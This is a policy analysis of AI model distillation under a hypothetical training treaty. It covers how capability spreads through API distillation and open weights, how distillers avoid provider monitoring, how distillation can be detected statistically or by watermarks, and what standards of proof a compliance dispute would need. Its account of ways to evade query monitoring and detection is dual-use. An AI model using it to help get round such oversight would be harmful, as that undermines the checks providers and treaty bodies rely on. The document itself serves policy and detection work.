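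A general index averages many skills, and a state may care about only one of them. In July, the British and American government institutes that test AI models compared K3 with leading American models at hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 cases and K3 in none.

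These differences look much larger than five points on the general index, but the gap may be smaller when measured in months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two open models from earlier in 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Query monitoring is only part of what protects these skills. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but an API customer would often get a refusal. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on distilling Fable because of such refusals. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so it would be a weaker teacher but would refuse less often.

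Developers can also limit what a distiller could learn from a published model by deliberately reducing some of its skills. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the new model's ability to write working attacks and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. Someone with the weights might still restore some of the skill through further training.

The general score can also understate an unmonitored teacher's ability in a particular skill. A specialised model that appears to be a year behind overall could match the frontier in the one skill a state wants. A treaty body should therefore calculate M − U separately for each skill the treaty is meant to limit. Epoch already publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and hacking.

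### How a student becomes an unmonitored teacher

A developer can distil a closed model through an API and then publish the student's weights. Other developers can then distil the student, so one successful campaign can spread capability to many of them. The closed model's provider cannot observe this second-generation distillation, even if it recorded every exchange in the original campaign.

Kimi K3 may be an example. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Anthropic has not confirmed the allegation. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. If the allegation is true, a model with some of Fable 5's abilities was free to download within 48 days of Fable 5's release.

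The timing also suggests a limit to how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Moonshot launched K3 only 37 days after Fable came out, and for part of that time Anthropic had switched Fable off to comply with the American export order. Moonshot had probably done most of K3's pretraining before Fable's release, so Fable's answers would mainly have shaped the later stages of training.

Observers disagree about whether K3 was surprisingly good. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the trend for Chinese models, so there is less need for a special explanation. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. It could equally mean that Moonshot concentrated on other skills.

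Whatever its origin, an open-weight student can be a better teacher than its score suggests. Its users can see its full reasoning and the probability it gives to every token, both of which closed providers usually withhold. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, a student improved far more by learning from a teacher's probabilities than by imitating its text. A state might therefore gain more from distilling an open model scoring 157 than from training on the text of a closed one scoring 162. The protected gap would then be smaller than the scores imply.

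If even one developer distils a closed model and publishes the resulting weights, others can use them as an open teacher, so monitoring has to stop nearly every developer that would do this. Suppose seven such developers each try to distil the same closed model, and the provider has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79 per cent.

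A treaty could require developers to declare any foreign teacher model before they publish a model's weights, and let the parties object. The parties would have to act quickly. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launch and planned to wait 12 days for K3.1 Pro. Under the deadlines suggested earlier, the accused state's first reply would arrive in time, within five days, but its full answer would be due within 60 days and would come long after the weights had spread. The treaty would therefore have to forbid publication until an inquiry ended, and developers with nothing to hide would resent the delay.

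### Providers in states outside the treaty

A provider in a country outside the treaty could advertise that it does not report its customers, and distillers would pay for that. K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Even if such a provider charged distillers three times K3.1 Pro's price, or $30, a campaign would cost only about a fifth more than in the earlier estimates, which assumed $25.

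Reporting duties would also push other customers toward providers abroad. A law firm or hospital might move because it didn't want its queries to reach an international body. The foreign provider would gain ordinary revenue, and the added traffic would make its distillation customers harder to detect. Distillers reportedly moved from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, which, if true, is the same kind of movement between companies.

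Two things would limit this shift. A provider with a strong model has its own reasons to stop rivals from copying it, although it could still sell access to a foreign state that was not a competitor. It may also lack the chips to serve everyone. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. But a provider short of chips can publish the weights and let others run the model, as Moonshot did, and that would be worse for the treaty.

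The provider's government may also want some control over foreign access. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) notes that open-source technology would receive automatic approval under the proposal. Such rules could let a government restrict foreign access to its closed models while its open-weight models continued to spread.

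The treaty's members would have three main ways to put pressure on outside providers. First, they could sell advanced chips only to companies that monitor queries and accept audits. Nuclear exporters have done something similar since 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to require most buyers to accept international inspections of all their nuclear activities. The group made an exception for India in 2008, which shows how strategic interests can weaken such a condition. Chip sales offer the most leverage over companies that are short of capacity, and little over those that already have enough chips or can buy them at home. Companies can also learn to manage with fewer chips. Moonshot says it raised K3's computing efficiency by 250 per cent under hardware constraints.

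Cloud contracts could require providers that rent computers in member countries to keep logs. The cloud company could then check their token counts against its own measurements of computer use. The same rule could cover cloud platforms that host open-weight models, which would expose distillers that lack enough chips of their own. A provider could avoid the rule by moving to servers in its own country, but this would take time and money.

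Members could also close their markets to unmonitored teacher models. Brand and Lambert describe an American order that keeps DeepSeek and its models out of civilian federal procurement. They note that it is unclear how the order applies to models that others have trained on DeepSeek's outputs, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models. If a treaty barred unmonitored teachers, members would have to decide whether to bar their students too, including those made by members' own companies. Exclusion hurts a company less if it gives its model away, though Moonshot would still lose some revenue because the K3 licence requires certain businesses that host the model to sign a separate agreement.

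None of these measures would influence a state that makes its own chips and has a large home market. China comes closest to that description, and its developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so its membership would be far more important to the treaty than that of most other states.

### What partial coverage is worth

Incomplete monitoring could still be useful, because very few companies make the strongest teachers. Thirteen models set a new record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. On 1 September, only eight models on the index scored above Kimi K3, the highest-scoring open model. Five were from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, so agreements with those two companies would have covered all eight.

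The agreements would have to cover all the leading companies at once, because the lead changes hands quickly. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 had held first place for much more than three months. However, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14), according to Epoch AI.

A state that could not query those companies would have to train on the outputs of weaker teacher models. It would also need chips and engineers to run a large open model itself, which would give a treaty's inspectors more to find. These disadvantages would matter to a state in a close race, but only slightly to one that can wait half a year.

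A training treaty could shrink this benefit by slowing the monitored models. If the best of them stayed at 162.5 while models from developers outside the treaty kept improving by 14 points a year, the outside models would close the current gap in about four and a half months. If every leading developer stopped improving its models at the same time, the gap could last for years, provided none of them published the weights of a stronger model. Rules on publishing weights would then matter more to the treaty than a higher detection rate.

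## What would count as proof in a compliance dispute

To prove that a state broke a training treaty through distillation, the accuser would have to show that someone made the queries, that one organisation was behind them, that the outputs trained a particular model, that this training broke the treaty, and that the state was responsible. The state could contest each of these points. The provider holds the records of the queries, but the accused developer holds the data that would show what it trained on, so neither can settle the whole case alone.

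### The evidence published so far

| What the accuser must prove | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made the queries | Exchange counts from Anthropic and OpenAI, without the logs | Moderate |
| One organisation made them | Network addresses and metadata that Anthropic says match named staff | Moderate for DeepSeek and Moonshot, weaker for the rest |
| The outputs trained a particular model | Statements by Anthropic about Qwen and by the US agencies about Kimi K3 | Weak |
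| The training broke the treaty | None, since there is no treaty | Not gradable |
| The state was responsible | The agencies' judgement that the Chinese government probably knew | Very weak |

The evidence that the queries took place is fairly good. Anthropic and OpenAI each accused Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning in July 2026, although they may have shared information with each other. Outsiders cannot check either account because neither company has published its records.

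The evidence linking the outputs to a model is much thinner. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows. It may have learned this from the engineering work Alibaba allegedly did with Claude. Anthropic has a stronger kind of evidence against SenseTime, which allegedly had Claude launch and monitor the training runs, but it does not name the resulting model.

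A developer might have collected its exchanges lawfully before a treaty took effect and breached the treaty only by training on them later. The accuser would then need to show when the training took place, as well as when the queries were made.

### What the model itself can reveal

The accuser can also look for evidence in the student model. The simplest evidence is output in which the model gives the wrong name for itself. Within days of DeepSeek V3's release in December 2024, users noticed that it often identified itself as ChatGPT.

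Output that names another company's model or policies proves little about distillation, because the public web contains a lot of AI-written text. In late 2023, Google's Gemini identified itself as Baidu's chatbot when asked in Chinese, and hardly anyone suspected Google of distilling Baidu. The same month, xAI's Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy, and an xAI engineer explained that its training data had picked up ChatGPT answers from the web. A careful distiller can also remove the teacher model's name from the data before training. If investigators test a model through the developer's own service, the service could be forwarding their questions to another company's model, so they should test published weights where they can.

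Writing style is harder to remove than a name. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to identify which laboratory's model had written a story or article, in *Frontier models need only one text*. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35 per cent of texts from eight other laboratories. They usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

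The result for K3 fits the agencies' claim that Moonshot trained it on Claude. The result for Qwen fits less well. The agencies also accuse Alibaba of distilling GPT-5, but the largest campaign alleged against the company targeted Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation only as a possible cause of the errors. The models doing the identifying were probably trained on much more text by Claude and GPT than by Kimi or Qwen, and may name the laboratories whose models' text is most common in their training data.

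A better test measures how the student changed. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier model from the same family. For each candidate teacher they calculate

score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S,

where ℓ_S is the student's average error in predicting the teacher's text and ℓ_R is the earlier model's error on the same text. If the error on teacher A's text fell from 1.20 to 0.90, A scores 0.30. If the error on teacher B's text fell from 1.10 to 1.00, B scores 0.10. The test picks A as the likely teacher, and reports distillation only if the gap between the two, here 0.20, is clearly above a threshold set on models whose history is known.

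Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small student models, and their method picked the right teacher from four candidates for every one. In another experiment, it identified the teacher of a student trained on only 32 examples. Evidence in the student could therefore expose distillation campaigns far too small for a provider to notice, at least if the student gets little other training afterward.

Deciding whether any distillation took place was harder than picking the teacher from a list of known candidates. When the researchers set the threshold using students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students with no false accusations. When they set it without examples from the true teacher and then removed that teacher from the list, the test identified a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases. An investigator who left the real teacher off the list could therefore blame the wrong company.

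Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, use the provider's own logs instead. They train many copies of a small model, half on the teacher's reasoning and half on ordinary reference answers, and check which group the suspect resembles when it predicts the teacher's logged text. For each logged answer, they compute how much better the suspect's result fits one group than the other, and they add up this evidence over 500 answers. Single answers were almost useless for telling the groups apart, but the total separated every distilled model from every independent one.

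The test also gives a p-value, the chance that an innocent model would look at least this suspicious. With M innocent copies, the lowest possible value is 1 / (M + 1), so the 50 copies in this experiment could not give a value below about 1 in 50. A value of 1 in 1,000 would take 999 copies, which would be very expensive for a frontier model. Because the innocent copies had learned from plain answers, the experiment does not show whether the test would clear a model that learned its reasoning from a different teacher or from the web. Chen and Du acknowledge that the test assumes the logged answers are in the suspect's training data, which may be hard to establish.

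| Test of the student | Distilled models detected | Innocent cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, threshold set with the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues, true teacher absent when setting the threshold | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues, published students of DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Rawat and colleagues, unusual characters typical of OpenAI's o1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 9, with smaller effects |
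| Chen and Du | All | About 2 per cent |

These are small models with simple histories, usually one teacher and one round of training. The tests also depend on reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, their accuracy at identifying R1 as the teacher fell to zero. A provider that hides its model's reasoning from customers still has the traces, so an auditor would need the provider's help to run the test properly.

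*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the teacher model gives unusually high probability to the suspected student's answers. An investigator could use this test without access to the student's weights. If the teacher is a closed model, however, only its provider can calculate the probabilities, so the accused could not repeat the test.

### When models share ancestors

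Rawat and colleagues also tried their method on models whose history is disputed. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers for DeepSeek-R1. A separate check for o1's unusual characters gave a gap of 0.937, compared with at most 0.073 for students the researchers had trained on o1. A gap more than 12 times as large as known distillation produced suggests that something else contributed. The researchers compared R1 with a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, which may have handled such characters badly.

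The same method ranked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview highest as possible teachers of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Few people would conclude from this that OpenAI distilled DeepSeek. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier model for comparison, and they suggest all these models could belong to one lineage influenced by o1. They describe the disputed cases as preliminary. One of them is an OpenAI employee and the study received funding from the company, so they deserve credit for publishing a result an opponent could use against OpenAI.

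In a treaty dispute, it would often be unclear why a student model resembles Claude. Its developer may have queried Claude directly, trained on an open model distilled from Claude, or trained on Claude's answers from the web. A provider's logs would support only an accusation of direct querying. Similarity tests can narrow the list of possible teachers, but they cannot by themselves show how the teacher's text reached the student.

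### Signals planted in advance

Providers can make their outputs easier to trace by watermarking them before anyone distils them. A common method uses a secret key and the preceding words to select a set of "green" tokens, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. Readers do not notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text acquires the same preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this trace radioactivity and reports strong detection even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. Text without a watermark was difficult to trace in the most realistic conditions.

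To test a suspect, an investigator has it predict n tokens and counts the green ones, K. If γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance,

z = (K − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n).

With 10,000 predictions and γ at one half, a model that was not trained on watermarked outputs should produce about 5,000 green tokens. A count of 5,300 gives a z-score of 6, and a score that high would occur by chance about once in a billion tests.

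This test assumes that an innocent model produces green tokens only as often as chance. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that a model may repeat green phrases from the text in its context without having trained on the watermark. If the provider did not apply the watermark token by token, an innocent model with a similar style will also produce green tokens more often than chance. If it produced them 52 per cent of the time instead of 50, the test would give a z of 4, and the apparent odds against innocence would be about 30,000 to 1.

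*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) reports that the strength of the trace depends on the share of marked text, the size of the student and how the developer trains it. Later training can weaken the trace. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adjusts the teacher's token probabilities to leave a fingerprint in students. Its method of checking errors would suit a treaty body. The researchers trained students in 100 trials with the fingerprint and 100 without it, then compared the observed false alarm rate with the rate their formula predicted.

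A provider can also plant particular answers. In 2010, Google attached irrelevant results to about 100 nonsense searches, and fewer than ten of them soon appeared on Microsoft's Bing. Microsoft replied that it had learned from what users of its browser toolbar clicked on. The planted results proved that information had travelled from Google to Bing, but the companies still disagreed about whether that was copying.

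Planted answers would be more useful if they identified the exchange they came from. For many questions, a model could give any of ten equally good answers, and the provider could choose among them with a secret key that varies by account. If an investigator asked a suspect model 200 questions from a campaign's logs, a model that had not trained on those exchanges would match the provider's answers about 20 times. A model that matched 60 times had almost certainly learned from those exchanges or from copies of them. General web text could not explain the result, but the model's developer might have bought the transcripts from a reseller.

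The provider would have to deposit a hash of the key with a neutral body before the suspect model came out. Otherwise the provider could search for coincidences afterwards and present them as planted answers. Wrong answers would harm ordinary customers, so the variants should differ only in harmless ways. Anthropic's disclosures do not mention any watermark or planted answer in the suspect models.

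### Standards of proof in older disputes

International bodies have required very different amounts of proof. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain could not show directly that Albania knew about the mines in its waters, because the evidence was on Albanian territory. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state in this position could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". Naval experts sent by the court visited the coast and concluded that Albanian lookouts must have noticed anyone laying mines. The court rejected a claim that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help, because such a grave charge needed more certainty.

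By this reasoning, an accuser in a distillation dispute could use inference to show what a student model was trained on, since the student model's developer controls that data. The accuser would have much less excuse for relying on inference about the queries, because the provider has direct evidence of them and can choose to show it.

The court went further in Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007. It required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and applied the same standard to attributing the acts to Serbia. That case concerned genocide, and a court would probably demand less for a breach of a training limit.

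Investigators at the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, need only "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone was responsible for an attack. A separate mission first established that chemical attacks took place at Ltamenah, Syria, in March 2017. The investigators then concluded by that standard in 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried them out with sarin and chlorine, although Syria had not let them visit the sites. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. A distillation treaty could divide the work similarly, with technical experts deciding whether a model was distilled from a foreign model and another body deciding who was responsible.

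The IAEA can act without proving that a state is building a bomb. Its board may report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. In 1992, the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let the agency inspect two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the board found that it had breached its obligations.

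This approach suits distillation because a state can be in breach for hiding records even if nobody can prove what they contain. But it works only if the treaty first requires developers to keep and show their training data. Without that duty, an honest developer that routinely deletes old data would look the same as one that destroyed evidence.

The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows what can happen when no neutral body rules on compliance. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but its inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, but did not publicly name it, as the 9M729, until late 2017. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres and made its own accusations about American launchers in Europe. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was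 the missile's container and launcher, but American officials stayed away because they could not determine the missile's range from a static display. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August. Its NATO allies had accepted the accusation, but much of the evidence was still secret.

### Matching proof to consequences

A treaty does not need one standard for every decision. Let W be the harm of acting against an innocent state and M the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does more good than harm when the probability of guilt is above

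W / (W + M).

Asking an innocent state for an explanation does it little harm. If missing a violation would be 19 times as harmful as asking needlessly, a 5 per cent probability of a violation is enough to justify asking. If wrongful sanctions would do nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the probability must reach 90 per cent to justify sanctions. These ratios are political judgements, but the gap between the two thresholds is why weak evidence can justify a request for an explanation but not sanctions.

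| Decision | Suitable standard | What the accuser must show |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | A specific suspicion with documents | Queries and a possible operator |
| Inspection of training data | Reasonable grounds | Queries, operator and some sign of training |
| Finding that a state has not shown compliance | Clear evidence that it withheld records it had to provide | The refusal, not the distillation |
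| Finding of a violation | Clear and convincing evidence | All five points |
| Sanctions, such as the loss of chip supplies | Fully convincing evidence that a neutral body has checked | All five points |

A panel should also assess the case as a whole by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, as with the six premises behind provider monitoring. If it is 80 per cent sure that the queries were made, 80 per cent sure who made them given that they were made, and 80 per cent sure that the answers were used for training given both, it should be only 51 per cent sure of all three.

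The public evidence against Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba would justify requests for an explanation, and probably inspections if a treaty allowed them, but it would not justify a finding in any of the three cases that China had broken a treaty.

### The September advisory as a test case

Anyone can check one claim by the NSA, CISA and FBI against public release dates. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled 12 listed American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3.

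OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the date of its *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released on 29 September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*. The table compares these dates with the release dates in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

| DeepSeek version | Released | Time since GPT-5's release | Time since Claude Sonnet 4.5's release |
|---|---|---|---|
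| V3 | 26 December 2024 | Not yet released | Not yet released |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Not yet released | Not yet released |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Not yet released | Not yet released |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Not yet released | Not yet released |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 14 days | Not yet released |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | 46 days | Not yet released |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 53 days | Same day |
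| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 116 days | 63 days |

The claim cannot be right as the agencies wrote it. Both versions of R1 came out before either American model. GPT-5 could have contributed only to V3.1 and later versions, and it came out just two weeks before V3.1, which left very little time to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could realistically have contributed only to V3.2, released in December. It came out at the end of September, which is too late for any reasonable reading of "mid-2025".

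A tribunal should not have to guess what an accuser meant, even though a generous reading could resolve most of the problems with this claim. The list fits the V3 series if the agencies meant late 2025 and used "V3" for every model up to V3.2. They may also have merged evidence about several campaigns into one paragraph, but R1 would still not fit.

Other entries are also imprecise. DeepSeek's list includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", though OpenAI has sold no models under exactly those names. Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, but OpenAI retired the original versions of GPT-3 in January 2024, well before the earliest activity the agencies describe. The agencies may have meant GPT-3.5.

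DeepSeek could still be guilty despite these mistakes, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before V3 and R1, and Claude 3.7 came out three months before R1-0528. But the agencies published a central claim without checking it against public release dates, which gives an accused state an easy reason to doubt the claims it cannot check. A treaty body should require a separate entry for each student version.

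The agencies' evidence on state responsibility is even weaker. They call it only "likely" that the Chinese government knew, and American intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they left a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the government did not know.

### Secret sources and the accuser's records

An accuser may have better evidence than it is willing to publish. Providers fear that revealing their detection methods would help distillers evade detection, and governments want to protect informants and intercepted messages. Courts have sometimes tolerated the withholding of evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against it.

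A panel that accepts secret evidence may be relying on false claims. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim was wrong, and much of it came from a single informant. The case against North Korea went better for the accusers because the IAEA had its own plutonium samples when the United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of the suspected sites, which an inspector could visit.

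Secret intelligence about distillation could likewise justify a question or help inspectors decide where to look, but a finding of violation should rest on evidence that the accused and a neutral expert can examine. The agencies' unconfirmed claim about Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 would not yet meet that standard, because the agencies have published no exchanges.

Because the provider controls its logs, it could also select or fabricate evidence. It could download an open-weight model, look for answers that happen to resemble Claude's, and present those as evidence. It could even write the model's answers into the logs, unless it had already deposited daily hashes of the logs. A neutral body, rather than the provider, should also choose which logged exchanges to test, because even honest investigators tend to select the most convincing-looking examples.

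### Inspecting the accused developer's training data

Training data could provide evidence that logs and similarity tests can't. An inspector could take 10,000 random answers from a suspected campaign and another 10,000 on similar subjects from unrelated customers, then search the developer's training data for both. If 4,000 of the campaign's answers and only 20 of the others turned up, ordinary web text would be a very poor explanation for the matches, though it would be a good one if about 20 of each turned up. The search would have to recognise close paraphrases, since distillers often clean or rewrite what they collect.

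The two companies should not exchange this material directly. The provider would learn a competitor's training methods, and the developer would receive thousands of answers from a frontier model. A thousand such answers have been enough to improve a strong student model. Inspectors could instead bring the samples to the developer's premises on a sealed computer and report only the number of matches.

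A guilty developer might present a clean dataset that it never used. To check, an inspector could choose a saved version of the model, repeat a short stretch of training on the declared data, and see whether the result matched the next saved version. If distilled answers affected 2 per cent of such stretches, a random sample of 100 would include at least one affected stretch 87 per cent of the time. The developer would have to keep its saved versions and a record of the exact order of its data, which few developers do unless required to. Repeating even short stretches of a frontier training run would also take a lot of computing power.

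Grading and task writing would leave little evidence, perhaps only scores, or tasks with no sign of their author. To investigate either, the inspector would need access to the developer's software, payment records and staff as well as its data.

Inspection would also let accused companies support their denials. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, former dean of a SenseTime research institute, said that Chinese companies had advanced by using lawful data sources. Outsiders can check that statement no better than they can check Anthropic's counts.

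China would probably not accept inspections that applied only to its own developers. If similarity to a foreign model were enough to justify an inspection request, the test that linked gpt-oss-120B to DeepSeek-R1 could justify a request to inspect OpenAI. The threshold should therefore include evidence that the developer queried the foreign model, whichever country the developer is in. If the evidence met that threshold and the state still refused an inspection, it could be found not to have shown compliance and face limited penalties until it let the inspectors in.
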